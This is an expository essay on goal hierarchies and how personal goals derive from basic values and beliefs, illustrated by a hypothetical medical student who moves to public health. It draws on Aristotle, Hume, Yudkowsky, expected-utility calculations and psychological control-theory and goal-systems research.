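# Goal Hierarchies: Personal Goals as Extrapolations of More Basic Values

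## Ends, means and the goals people state

A goal hierarchy is an ordering of goals in which a person pursues each lower goal for the sake of one or more higher ones. A student revises for an exam to pass a course, takes the course to get a degree, and wants the degree to get a job. Philosophers have asked since antiquity where such chains stop. A more recent claim is that many of the goals people name when asked what they want from life, such as becoming a doctor or working for a particular cause, are shortcuts, or working conclusions they have drawn from their beliefs about the world and a small number of more basic values. If so, someone can give up such a goal without any change in what they ultimately want.

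In a hypothetical case, Nadia has told everyone since she was sixteen that she is going to be a doctor. She gets into medical school and does well for two years, but in the third she leaves for a degree in public health, the field that works on the health of whole populations through things like vaccination, clean water and tobacco taxes. Her parents think she has changed, while Nadia thinks she still wants what she always wanted. Either could be right, because there are at least four different possible explanations for her decision to leave.

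Perhaps she went into medicine to help sick people, assuming that doctors do most of the helping, and then a course in epidemiology persuaded her that she could do more through prevention (the next section gives figures). Or her beliefs may have stayed the same while her circumstances changed. Her funding could have ended, for example, leaving public health as the only programme she could still afford. It could also be that her idea of "helping people" was always vague. At sixteen she pictured herself at a patient's bedside, and after two years on the wards she has come to think that helping includes people she will never meet because they will never fall ill. Philosophers call this *specification*. Or her values may have changed, so that she no longer cares much about other people's health and wants influence over policy, or evenings at home.

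The four stories can combine, and Nadia's own account may not distinguish them. She would say "I can do more good there" in most of them, and she might say it sincerely in all four.

An *end* is something a person wants at least partly for its own sake. A *means* is something a person wants because they expect it to bring about something else. A *basic value* is an end from which a person's more particular goals derive. Not every end is a basic value. For example, Nadia may love singing in a choir for its own sake without deriving any other goals from it. A *stated goal* is whatever a person says they are aiming at, such as "I'm going to be a doctor", and may be an end, a means or both.

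*How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit* (Höchli, Brügger and Messner, 2018) illustrates a goal hierarchy with exercise. Doing forty push-ups on a Wednesday afternoon serves the goal of being in good physical shape, which in turn serves the goal of being healthy. Nadia's hierarchy would run from Friday's anatomy exam up through her degree and licence to helping sick people. It would also branch, because the same degree promised her a decent income and pleased her father.

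One way to climb a hierarchy is to keep asking why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) starts with someone who thinks it good to help others in need. Asked why, this person might say it is good that people's needs be satisfied. Asked what is good about that, they might say that it brings people pleasure, or that it just is good. The entry argues that if one thing gets its goodness from a second, and the second from a third, the chain must eventually reach something whose goodness does not come from anything else. This argument concerns what is good, which is separate from what Nadia wants. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns that people often confuse the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness with the one between ends and means. But Nadia can be asked the same questions, and it is just as unclear where she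 should stop. She might stop at people's needs or go on to their pleasure.

Nussbaum and Sen (1987), in *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions*, met the difficulty on a larger scale when they tried to say which values are central to a whole society. They pointed out that some values are instrumental to others, and that people can sometimes see this immediately but sometimes need probing analysis to discover it. They did not think finding a society's "basic" values was simple, and there is no obvious reason why finding one person's should be simpler.

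### Three kinds of desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sorts desires into three kinds, two of which correspond to ends and means. An *intrinsic* desire is for something a person wants for itself, as many parents want their children to do well. An *instrumental* desire is for something that would help bring about something else. Nadia, for example, wants to pass anatomy to get her licence, and would happily skip the exam if she could get the licence without it.

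A *realizer* desire is for something that would be an instance of what the person wants, while an instrumental desire is for something that would cause it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone woken at night by a drunken reveller wants both to yell and to hold back. If they care about being civil, holding back is itself an instance of civil behaviour. If they also fear that the reveller will throw rocks at the window, holding back is also a means of keeping the window unbroken.

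For Nadia, getting a licence is a means to helping patients, but setting a child's broken arm is itself an instance of helping. So when she stops wanting to work at the bedside, she may have changed her mind about causes (for example, by concluding that vaccines prevent more harm than surgeons repair) or about what counts as helping. Health statistics are directly relevant to the question about causes, but much less relevant to what counts as helping.

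A person can also want something both for itself and for its results. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a father wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would lose sleep otherwise. In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon sorts good things into three groups. He says we welcome harmless pleasures for their own sake, and want knowledge, sight and health both for their own sake and for their results. The third group, which includes exercise, ways of making money and the physician's art, is disagreeable, and we choose these things only for their results. If Nadia saw medicine as Glaucon did, she would lose nothing by leaving it once she found a better way to achieve health. Many doctors would disagree with that description of their work.

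In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that we choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for the sake of happiness but also for themselves, since we would still choose them if nothing resulted from them. He thinks happiness is the only thing we always choose for itself and never for the sake of anything else. The same test applies to personal goals, whether or not he is right about happiness. Would Nadia still want to be a doctor if she knew that all her patients would recover just as well without her? If so, medicine was partly an end for her. She could then leave for public health on excellent evidence and still miss the wards for years. Missing them would not show that her ends had changed, because she would have given up one thing she wanted for itself to get more of another.

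### From a value to a particular aim

Philosophers mostly agree that people form instrumental and realizer desires by reasoning, consciously or not. Someone who wants one thing comes to think that a second thing would make it more likely, or would be an instance of it, and so comes to want the second thing too. In a rational person, all else being equal, the new desire is stronger the more they want the original thing and the more useful the second thing seems.

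A personal goal is an *extrapolation* of a more basic value when a person uses their beliefs to derive the goal from that value. At sixteen, Nadia wanted sick people to get better. She believed that doctors made this happen and that she was good enough at science to become one, so she decided to go to medical school. After that, she had no reason to keep repeating the reasoning. She remembered the goal, told people about it and planned her life around it, and by her third year it may have come to mind much more readily than the reasons for it. This shortcut is convenient but risky, because one of the beliefs behind the goal can become outdated while the goal stays the same.

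The word "extrapolation" has another use that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Extrapolating from Fred's actual beliefs leads to box A, whereas Yudkowsky extrapolates to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which leads to box B.

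### Why it matters whether the end or the means changed

Fred made a mistake, as he will agree once someone opens the boxes. A goal that a person holds as a means can be mistaken in the same way. If Nadia was wrong about how much good she would do as a doctor, then becoming one was a mistaken goal by her own standards. If her funding ended, the goal was sound but she could no longer reach it. But if she has stopped caring about other people's health, that change doesn't show that she was wrong at sixteen, and philosophers dispute whether an end can be mistaken at all.

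Nussbaum and Sen make a similar distinction in discussing what economic development does to traditional values. In *object failure*, new technology makes a life of free, unroutined work hard to lead, though people still value such a life. In *value rejection*, people stop valuing that spontaneity. Object failure is plainly a loss, because people still hold the value by which they measure it. After value rejection, neither the old values nor the new ones can settle automatically whether anyone has lost anything. Nussbaum and Sen therefore look at how the rejection came about, and hold that it must command respect if it is based on reasoned criticism that draws on new facts or a new understanding of old ones. They also concede that the two processes are related, since people often stop valuing what they cannot have. If Nadia failed her exams and then discovered that she had never much cared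 for medicine, that discovery would deserve a second look.

Suppose she had also promised herself, at sixteen, that she would be a doctor. She has broken the promise if she meant the profession itself, but she may be keeping it in another way if the profession stood in for helping the sick. Some philosophers would deny that she made a promise at all. Marcus Singer argued that a duty to someone gives that person a right, that anyone who holds a right can give it up and so release the other party, and that nobody can release themselves from a duty. He concluded that nobody has duties to themselves. On his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, people who "promise themselves" something are expressing their resolve to do it. Others reject one or another of his premises, so the question remains open.

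*Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) presumes that something goes wrong when a person abandons a resolution without good reason, though it notes that philosophers dispute whether rationality makes such demands across time. Learning that prevention saves more lives seems like a good reason, but a bad reason can seem just as good to the person who has it. Richard Holton, whose account Liberman examines, argues that temptation often works by corrupting a person's judgement rather than overpowering it. People who foresee that they will give in are uncomfortable with the thought of acting against what they believe is best, so they change the belief. An exhausted medical student who longs for a normal week may sincerely come to believe that public health does more good. Her ends are the same and only her belief has changed, which would ordinarily count as learning something, but she changed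 it because it was convenient.

The difference also determines what kind of argument Nadia is having with her friend Tomas, who stays in medicine and thinks she is making an error. The philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The methods of science can normally settle disagreements in belief, according to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, but two people may agree about the facts and still be at odds. If Nadia and Tomas both want as many people as possible to be healthy, and differ only over where a young graduate can do most, better data could end the argument. If Tomas wants to look after patients for its own sake, he can accept all her data and still reasonably stay in medicine. Stevenson thought a moral problem could also be personal, when one individual is uncertain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's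 *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. Nadia may well have argued both sides with herself before she argued with Tomas.

### The rival views

People disagree much more about where intrinsic desires come from than about where instrumental ones do, and the competing explanations of cases like Nadia's differ mainly on this. One view is that people have a fairly small stock of basic values, and that most of the goals they state follow from these together with their beliefs. Another is that people reason about what their ends are as well as how to achieve them, because nobody can pursue an end as vague as helping people until they have worked out what would count as achieving it. A third is that means can become ends, so that a student who took up medicine for the patients' sake can come to want it for itself. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *In Praise of Desire* discusses a theory that could explain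 this, on which the brain's reward system creates new intrinsic desires for whatever a person finds rewarding. Others doubt that people have a fixed layer of basic values, and suspect that what people treat as fundamental changes with their situation and with how the question is asked.

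## The view that goals are derived from basic values and beliefs

Suppose an observer knew the few things Nadia wants for their own sake, how much she cares about each, and everything she believes about the world. If her goals derive from basic values, the observer could predict that she would apply to medical school and what sort of news would make her leave.

The idea that some goals serve higher goals goes back at least to Aristotle, who opens *Nicomachean Ethics* with crafts that serve other crafts. People make bridles so that others can ride, and soldiers ride so that the general can win. Aristotle thinks we should prefer the higher end in each case. He adds that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would never end and our desire would be "empty and vain".

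Hume, in the first appendix to *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), applied the same reasoning to a man who exercises. If asked why he exercises, the man will say that he wants to keep his health, and if asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. He can't give a reason for hating pain. He might also say that he needs health to do his job, does the job for money and wants money for the pleasure it buys. Hume thought it absurd to ask why he wants pleasure. In Hume's view, we use reason to work out which things lead to which, but our ends come from feeling, and if we were indifferent to an end, we would also be indifferent to the means.

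### What the regress argument proves

Philosophers call this a regress argument, because it starts from a chain that would otherwise run back forever. People often draw a stronger conclusion from it than it supports.

This argument does not quite prove that anyone wants something for itself. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, notes a gap in Aristotle's version. Even if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain might not go on to infinity, because it could run in a circle. Hume's longer chain needs only one more step to do so, since a man who wants health in order to work, and works for money, might want the money to pay his doctor. If all of someone's wants formed such a loop, we would think something had gone wrong with their life, which may be all Aristotle meant by "empty and vain", but nothing makes it impossible. Hume's example of pain is more convincing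 than the general argument, because hardly anyone needs a further purpose for wanting a toothache to stop.

The argument also doesn't prove that all chains stop at the same place, just as the fact that every child has a mother doesn't prove that one woman is the mother of every child. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, describes the long-standing charge that Aristotle made this mistake when he moved from "every action aims at some good" to "there is one good at which all actions aim". Aristotle's defenders reply that the sentence begins with "if". Vranas reads him as supposing that there is an end for everything we do, and then validly concluding that this end cannot itself be a means. *Nicomachean Ethics* also allows for several final ends. According to *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, Aristotle has in mind a branching tree of purposes with a single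 highest good at the top, but accepts that there may be several such trees. Nadia would then have one tree for relieving suffering and a much smaller one for her choir.

A chain of goals need not end in pleasure or the absence of pain, as both of Hume's do. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes a philosopher who insists that a mother helps her son only because believing that he is well makes her happy. But she might die pushing him out of the path of a truck, and she could hardly expect to enjoy that. The philosopher answers that she must have felt her decision was important. Yudkowsky objects that this changes the subject from the future she was trying to bring about to the state of mind that made her act. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, gives a similar example of a writer who struggles through her last months to finish a book. Her goal is that people read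 it after her death, not that she believes they will. So even if Nadia enjoys helping people, it doesn't follow that she helps them for the enjoyment.

The things at the top of a chain can also be concrete. A person can want a particular pain to stop or a particular sister to live, although people who list basic values tend to write abstract nouns like health, freedom or knowledge. Aristotle remarks that a doctor studies the health of a particular man more than health in general, because he heals individuals. If Nadia had gone into medicine because her brother was sick, her end might simply have been for him to get better, and data about populations would then be irrelevant to it.

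Ends can also change. The regress argument concerns what a person wants at one moment, and doesn't show that they will want the same things later. Aristotle himself observed that the same man identifies happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor.

Finally, people may not know what their ends are. Hume's man readily gives two different answers when asked why he wants health, and Hume does not say how the man could find out which is true, or whether both are. Yudkowsky doubts that we even store the history of how we came to value things. He thinks we have to reconstruct it by asking ourselves what we would do in invented dilemmas, which can easily mislead us. In one of his examples, a person who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may take a moment to notice that reducing crime isn't an end either, and that it matters because of people's lives and happiness. An opponent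 of the ban may want less crime too, but also care about freedom, which could be an end for this person or another means.

The regress argument therefore doesn't establish how many ends a person has. It is as consistent with two hundred unrelated ends, each at the top of a short chain, as it is with two. The claim that people derive most of their goals from a few values needs other support, and the best is how much it would explain. Suppose that within a single month Nadia stops reading about surgery, loses interest in hospital placements and starts teaching herself statistics. If these goals were independent, it would be a coincidence that all three changed at once. But if they all depended on her belief that doctors do the most good, a change in that belief would explain all three.

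### A decision in four parts

To make this explanation precise, we have to separate what a person values from what they believe. Yudkowsky points out that ordinary English blurs the two, because we use the same verb in "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin". He first tries defining means as things we want only for their expected consequences, and ends as things we want whatever their consequences. But nobody would save their sister if doing so caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, and it would be odd to conclude from this that her life had only ever been a means.

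He therefore sets English aside and describes an idealised decision-maker with four components:

- a list of possible outcomes (the sister lives, or she dies)
- a list of possible actions (give her penicillin, or don't)
- a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how good it is (1 if she lives, 0 if she dies)
- a conditional probability for each outcome given each action (with penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3)

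The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of the utility of the outcome multiplied by its probability if one takes that action:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Giving penicillin scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Withholding it scores 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. The decision-maker picks the action with the highest score and gives the penicillin.

The utilities contain all of the decision-maker's values, and the probabilities contain all of its beliefs about what leads to what. Either can change while the other stays the same. For example, if the decision-maker came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would try to keep the drug away from the sister, even though its utilities hadn't changed.

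The model also resolves the black hole puzzle. An outcome includes everything that happens, so "the sister recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome with a very low score. The sister's life still counts for its own sake in that score, but other losses outweigh it.

### Why means disappear and then return

None of the four components is a means. Penicillin appears only as part of an action, and the model assigns no separate value to having it in the house or getting it into the sister's blood. Actions lead directly to outcomes, so there are no intermediate steps for anyone to want.

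Yudkowsky reintroduces means by adding the steps between an action and its outcome. Suppose that some state B usually leads to an outcome C, however one reaches B. A planner who wants C can then look for a B that leads to C, and then for an action that leads to B. B now has what he calls instrumental value. This value adds nothing to the final score, and the planner tracks it only to make planning easier.

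Storing an intermediate goal can make planning much easier. Suppose Nadia, at sixteen, has six years to plan and ten options each year. That gives a million possible sequences, too many to think through. If she settles on getting into medical school at the halfway point, she can plan the three years before it and the three years after it separately, with a thousand options for each, or two thousand in total. In practice she would consider only a few dozen, but she couldn't do even that sensibly without an intermediate goal. "I'm going to be a doctor" is a stored result of this kind.

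This also explains how a few basic values could account for all the things people bother to do. A creature whose only end was to spread its genes would still eat, because it would otherwise die without descendants, though Yudkowsky mentions the mistaken idea that it would starve unless eating were also an end. People likewise open car doors all their lives without valuing open car doors.

This shortcut fails when the usual regularity doesn't hold. If you want to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, you need to get into your car, but you wouldn't rip off the door with a steam shovel to get in. Getting into the car usually leads to driving it, but getting in that way wouldn't. Yudkowsky borrows the programmers' term "leaky abstraction" for a shortcut like this, which hides the details well enough until they matter. You then have to set aside the stored value and work out what the action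 would lead to. A medical licence is useful to Nadia because people who hold one can usually treat patients. If she bought a forged one, she would still lack the knowledge she needs to treat them.

Errors can also build up when people derive new means from old ones without checking them against the end. Nadia wants a secure living, decides that she therefore needs a high income, and so aims for the best-paid specialty. Each step looks reasonable given the previous one, but if half the trainees in that specialty burn out and leave, she has made her living less secure.

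Yudkowsky thinks people rarely make such mistakes with plans of their own. For example, someone planning to drive to the supermarket for chocolate drops the plan on hearing that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate there. That is plausible for a trip planned five minutes ago, when the reason for it is still in mind, but less so for a career chosen at sixteen. Some philosophers, including Michael Smith, hold that wanting a means is just wanting the end and connecting that desire in the right way with a belief that the means will lead to it. If so, Nadia would stop wanting to be a doctor, at least as a means, as soon as she lost that belief. But people often remember that they need to go to the chemist and have to stop to think why. If they can remember the errand without the reason for it, they can also keep the errand after the reason has gone. Experiments on what happens to a goal whose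 purpose has disappeared are discussed later.

### Nadia's sum

An example with two basic values shows how Nadia's goal could change while her values stay the same. She wants to relieve suffering and to have security, meaning a steady income from a job she is unlikely to lose, and she gives each value a weight of 5. After her epidemiology course, she thinks a career in public health would give her a 0.8 chance of relieving as much suffering as she hopes to, compared with 0.5 in medicine. But she has heard that public health jobs depend on short-term grants, so she puts her chance of security there at 0.4, compared with 0.9 in medicine.

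| Career | Relief of suffering (weight 5) | Security (weight 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.5 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Public health, as she first sees it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Public health, after the news about jobs | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.5 |

Medicine scores 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.9 = 7.0 and public health scores 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.4 = 6.0, so she stays in medicine, even though the course has already persuaded her that prevention does more good. Then she learns that most recent public health graduates have permanent posts, and she raises her estimate of security from 0.4 to 0.7. With both weights still at 5, public health now scores 7.5, and she applies to transfer.

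The two careers would tie if Nadia put security in public health at 0.6. If the news had raised her estimate only to 0.55, she would have carried on with medicine, and nobody would have noticed that her belief had changed. Beliefs can shift slightly for years before a goal suddenly changes. A friend who abandons a lifelong ambition in a week may be responding to a fairly small last piece of news, even if it looks as though something deep has changed. A change in the weights could also have led Nadia to choose public health. Whether her conduct could reveal if it was her beliefs or the weights that had changed is a separate problem.

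The calculation leaves out Nadia's attitude to risk. If her chances of relieving suffering and of finding security are independent, she has a 5 per cent chance of getting neither in medicine (0.5 × 0.1) and a 6 per cent chance in public health (0.2 × 0.3). If she most wanted to avoid getting neither, she could stay in medicine without changing her weights or beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* lists this among several doubts about whether rational people must always maximise expected utility. They may also be content with what is good enough, or treat an earlier plan as more or less settled instead of repeatedly recalculating. Nadia might not think a difference of half a point is worth three years of training.

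Given these doubts, the formula is too simple. Two people with the same basic values and beliefs could have different goals because one is more cautious or more inclined to stick to a plan. But a change in belief can still change a derived goal, and this part of the view matters most for judging Nadia's decision.

### Correcting a goal for false beliefs

If Nadia's 0.4 was wrong, then staying in medicine was a mistake by her own standards. Hume described this kind of mistake in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that a passion can conflict with reason only so far as some judgement accompanies it, either because we fear or hope for something that does not exist or because we choose means that are not sufficient for our end. In both cases the passion gives way once we see the error. For example, Hume might long for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but he stops longing for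 it when someone convinces him that it doesn't.

Many later philosophers turned this into a procedure. Before asking what would best satisfy someone's desires, they *launder* the desires, counting only those the person would still have if they knew the relevant facts and thought about them calmly. Laundering would remove Nadia's goal of becoming a doctor, to the extent that it depended on the figure of 0.4, but leave her wish to relieve suffering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is easy to go further and also remove desires that seem objectionable in themselves, even if the person would keep them after learning all the facts. Doing so departs from Hume, because it judges ends by a standard that does not come from the person who holds them.

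Fehige avoids most of this laundering by defining desire strictly. On his account, roughly, you desire something if imagining it fully and vividly would please you while you were calm, sober, awake and undisturbed by other thoughts. He counts only desires for things as ends in themselves, so a desire based on a false belief about consequences is excluded without needing correction. Nadia could apply this test by picturing an ordinary working day as a doctor, including the paperwork and night shifts, and setting aside any thought of the good it did. If the picture still pleased her, medicine would be partly an end for her, and no fact about permanent posts in public health could show that part of her goal to be an error.

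He also suggests doing this every now and then, to avoid working for ends that "ceased to charm us ten years ago". But people have to imagine the thing accurately, which is difficult. At sixteen, Nadia had never seen a ward at four in the morning, and the job she pictured so happily may have been very different from the real one.

A goal can rest on a false belief without being foolish. In an example the encyclopedia borrows from Judith Thomson, you flip the light switch in your dark office so that you can read, and through coincidences nobody could have foreseen, this causes a dangerous flash in the house next door. You had a strong reason not to flip the switch, but you acted perfectly rationally. If all the evidence Nadia could reasonably have found pointed to 0.4, then her goal was mistaken but rational, like flipping the switch. But if she was repeating something she overheard in a corridor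 and never checked, she also deserves some criticism.

### Must anyone take the means to their ends?

Fehige defines *instrumentalism* as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. The view that goals derive from basic values does not require instrumentalism, because someone could derive all their goals from a few values and still have chosen those values badly. But the two views fit together naturally, and Hume seems to hold something like both when he says that reason can never account for our ultimate ends. Hume's claim is stronger than the regress argument supports, because a chain of "what for?" questions can run out while other questions about the end, such as what exactly it consists of, remain open.

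Instrumentalism can recommend changing one's ends, because some sets of desires are easier to satisfy than others. A person who wants their desires satisfied therefore has a reason to get rid of a craving for cigarettes or a hopeless love. Fehige challenges his opponents to find a case in which reason recommends changing a desire even though the change would not increase overall satisfaction.

The usual objection is that instrumentalists rely on a norm they have not defended. Suppose Nadia wants to relieve suffering, knows that working in public health is the best way to do it, has no reason against it, and still doesn't pursue it. An instrumentalist will call her irrational. But this assumes that people ought to take the means to their ends whether or not they want to be consistent, a norm that does not come from any of Nadia's desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the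 problem, if a scientific picture of the world has no room for objective norms about which ends to have, it is hard to see why it should have room for this one.

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, describes being pulled in two directions. A would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason to poison someone just by making it his goal to kill them, so having an end does not seem to create reasons. Yet if he sets out to kill and then forgets to buy the poison, he is irrational in the same way as a kind person who forgets to buy medicine. A common way to accommodate both thoughts is to say that it is irrational only to have an end while failing to take the necessary means, so the murderer can correct his irrationality by giving up the murder.

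Raz thinks that we have reasons to help bring about whatever is valuable, whether or not it is one of our ends. He describes a mother called Annabel who cares only about her career, so feeding her two-year-old is not one of her ends. He argues that she still has a reason to feed the child, and therefore a reason to buy food. This is awkward for instrumentalists, who can find such a reason only by pointing to something else Annabel wants, such as staying out of court.

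The instrumentalist's best reply appeals to a person's own good. Fehige argues that this good must have something to do with the person's mind, since sunshine does nothing for someone who gets nothing out of it. Pleasure clearly counts, but it is not enough on its own. If it were, we would be doing people a favour by connecting them to a pleasure machine in their sleep, even if they had vehemently refused it beforehand. What people want has to count as well, and since they also want pleasure, Fehige concludes that a person's good consists in getting what they want. Most of us would agree that someone who believes an action is best for them and doesn't do it is being irrational. If "best for them" means "best satisfies their desires", then it is rational for people to do what they think will best satisfy their desires, and that includes taking the means to their ends.

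This is a real defence, but it still relies on the norm that it is irrational not to do what you believe is best for you. Fehige has replaced an abstract principle about means and ends with one that hardly anybody would dispute in ordinary life, but he has not shown how to do without norms altogether. Anyone who thinks that some things are good for us whether we want them or not will also reject the step from a person's good to their desires.

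A more thorough sceptic could deny that anyone is obliged to take the means to their ends. The encyclopedia suggests that this may have been the historical Hume's own position. Even this would not refute the claim that people derive their goals from values and beliefs, because that claim only describes how people arrive at their goals. The sceptic could no longer tell Nadia that she ought to transfer, but could still tell her that 0.4 was the wrong figure, since whether public health graduates find permanent jobs does not depend on any theory of practical reason.

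## How psychologists model goals in levels

Nadia could use her sum to choose a career, but it didn't explain how wanting to relieve suffering leads her to study an anatomy textbook on a Thursday night. Psychologists have tried to explain this with models in which goals sit at several levels and higher goals control lower ones.

### Loops that set targets for other loops

One such model is based on an idea from engineering, the negative feedback loop. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and runs the heating until the two match. The setting is the loop's *reference value*. The loop works whether the room is cold because of the weather or an open window.

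William Powers, who trained in physics and engineering, thought that people work the same way. In his foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989), Richard Marken argues that living things can get the same result repeatedly only by constantly adjusting what they do. A driver in a gusty wind, for example, has to keep moving the wheel to stay in her lane.

A single loop can keep a car in its lane but can't set its destination. Powers (1960) therefore proposed a hierarchy in which higher loops set the reference values of lower ones. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, 2011) describes the full model as many loops running at once in layers. *Goals and Behavior* (Carver and Scheier, 2012) treats "reference value" and "goal" as interchangeable for most practical purposes, which places the goals people can name in the same hierarchy.

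Suppose Tomas decides that he wants to be healthy. He compares the way he lives with his idea of a healthy person and sees a gap. No single action would close it, so the top loop sets being in good physical shape as the target for the loop below. At that level, he notices that he is out of breath by the third flight of stairs, which leads to a narrower target of forty push-ups on Wednesday afternoon. On Wednesday he counts twenty-five, compares that with forty and keeps going. Lower loops keep his back straight and adjust the effort in his arms as they tire. Each level only needs to set a target for the next, so the wish to be healthy doesn't have to specify any of these movements.

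Asking Tomas why he pursues a goal identifies a higher goal in this hierarchy, and asking how he pursues it identifies a lower one. In their review, Höchli and colleagues call the top level *superordinate* goals and the bottom level *subordinate* goals, with intermediate goals between them. They place values one step above superordinate goals but acknowledge that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

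The model accounts well for people who change what they do without changing what they want. In an example from the review, a woman who jogs twice a week to be healthy sprains her ankle. She is still less healthy than she wants to be, so she takes up yoga or eats better. Nadia's move to public health could be a larger adjustment of the same kind. In two studies described in *The Structure of Goals*, people whose goals formed a clearer hierarchy coped better with frustration and with bad news about their progress. That fits the model, though people who cope well may simply be better at organising their goals.

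However, the links between levels differ in kind. Tomas's desire to do push-ups is instrumental, but his desire for fitness is arguably a realizer desire, since being in good shape is part of being healthy. Asking "Why?" leads to a higher-level goal in both cases, so a diagram of someone's goals may not distinguish the two kinds of link.

The model also explains little about the highest level. In his 1960 paper, Powers attributed the highest reference values to noise, or to the random action of a separate system. In the preface to *Living Control Systems*, he later wrote that someone who changes their most general outlook has to reorganise everything beneath it, which can take years. He added that the levels adjust to one another at the same time. If so, a change at the top may look from outside like a long series of small changes lower down.

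### One goal with many means, one means with many goals

*Goal systems theory*, set out in *A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002), treats goals and means as ideas linked in memory. The stronger the link, the more readily thinking of one brings the other to mind. The theory uses the pattern of these links to predict when people will swap one means for another.

Most goals can be reached by several means. Etkin (2023), in *Variety among Means*, calls these the goal's *equifinality set*. A person with a large set can replace a means that fails, as the jogger did. Höchli and colleagues review research in which people who listed several ways to acquire a desired quality thought it much easier to acquire than people who listed only one. But having alternatives also makes each one easier to drop. According to *Comparison of Two Theory-Based, Fully Automated Telephone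 Interventions*, the theory predicts that the more people see a goal as interchangeable with another, the worse they will be at keeping it up. Someone who regards exercise and a good diet as two routes to health may stop exercising once the diet is going well, without caring any less about health.

A means can also be *multifinal*, serving several goals at once. Sleeping eight hours a night might make Tomas healthier and more patient with his family. A multifinal means is harder to replace, because a substitute has to serve all the same goals. In the five experiments in *The multifinality constraints effect*, people with several goals in mind accepted only those means that helped, or at least did not harm, all of them. When one goal became much more important, people suppressed the others and so accepted a wider range of means.

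When Nadia is thinking about her patients, her income and her father's approval all at once, public health may not occur to her as an option. After a child on her ward dies of measles, she may think only about preventing disease, and public health looks like an obvious option. Her ends and beliefs could be the same in both cases.

This is why the result is more a network than a tree. In a tree, each goal has exactly one goal above it as its reason, so a person should give up the goal when that reason no longer holds. Nadia has three reasons for her goal. If epidemiology removed the first, she might still stay in medicine for the other two, and a friend could wrongly conclude that she had never cared about the sick.

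Things other than evidence also affect how strongly people link a means to a goal. Adding a second goal to a means tends to make people think it less effective for the first, which researchers call the *dilution effect*. For example, people would expect a mouthwash that prevents cavities and whitens teeth to be worse at whitening than one that only whitens. In *Counterfinality*, Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues (2018) predicted that people would think a means more effective if it harmed some other goal. They asked 96 Americans with tattoos why they had got one, how much it had hurt and how well it had served its purpose. Those who remembered more pain rated the tattoo as more effective (a correlation of 0.42). In an experiment with 49 students, some saw a mouthwash with the slogan "It burns – but it kills the germs" and others saw one that promised no burn. The students thought the burning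 version more unpleasant, and the more unpleasant they thought the mouthwash, the more effective they expected it to be.

People who have suffered for something like to think it was worth it, which could also explain the tattoo result. The mouthwash experiment avoids this problem because reading a label isn't painful, but the experiment was small, and a burning sensation may be a reasonable sign of a strong disinfectant. If the effect is real, it complicates the idea that people derive goals from values and beliefs in an orderly way. For example, Nadia might believe that medicine does a lot of good partly because the training is so gruelling.

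### Rigoli's account of ultimate values

Neither model explains why one person's highest goal is knowledge and another's is military glory. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, tries to explain this with a three-level hierarchy. He puts what he calls *basic values* at the bottom, meaning inbuilt rewards and punishments such as food, pain, admiration or the sight of someone else suffering. He thinks these are much the same in everyone. A basic value in the sense used so far would normally be at the top of his hierarchy.

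Rigoli's middle level consists of *contextual values*, which are things worth doing in a particular situation because they lead to inbuilt rewards there. The top level consists of *ultimate values*, which are rules or goals a person follows in every situation. They can be broad, like "follow God's commandments", or specific, like "get a PhD", so "become a doctor" would qualify.

His example is Alexander the Great, who has to choose between conquest, philosophy and luxury. Each goal would lead him to act differently on the battlefield, at the palace and in the agora (the public square), and each action has some probability of bringing an inbuilt reward. The last column averages these probabilities, assuming he expects to be in the three places equally often.

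| Ultimate value | Battlefield | Palace | Agora | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Charge the enemy: 0.9 | Motivate the nobles: 0.4 | Parade: 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | Flee: 0.2 | Talk to philosophers: 0.4 | Talk to philosophers: 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | Flee: 0.2 | Drink: 0.6 | Court women: 0.3 | 0.37 |

The brain then works backwards. It takes reward as given and asks which ultimate value would most probably have led to it. By Bayes' rule:

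P(value | reward) = P(reward | value) × P(value) / P(reward)

P(value) is how attractive each option was to begin with. If all three were equally attractive, conquest would get 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.37 + 0.37), or 0.5, and the others 0.25 each. Alexander chooses conquest because it has the highest figure, and from then on he pursues it everywhere. At the palace he motivates the nobles, even though drinking would be more rewarding.

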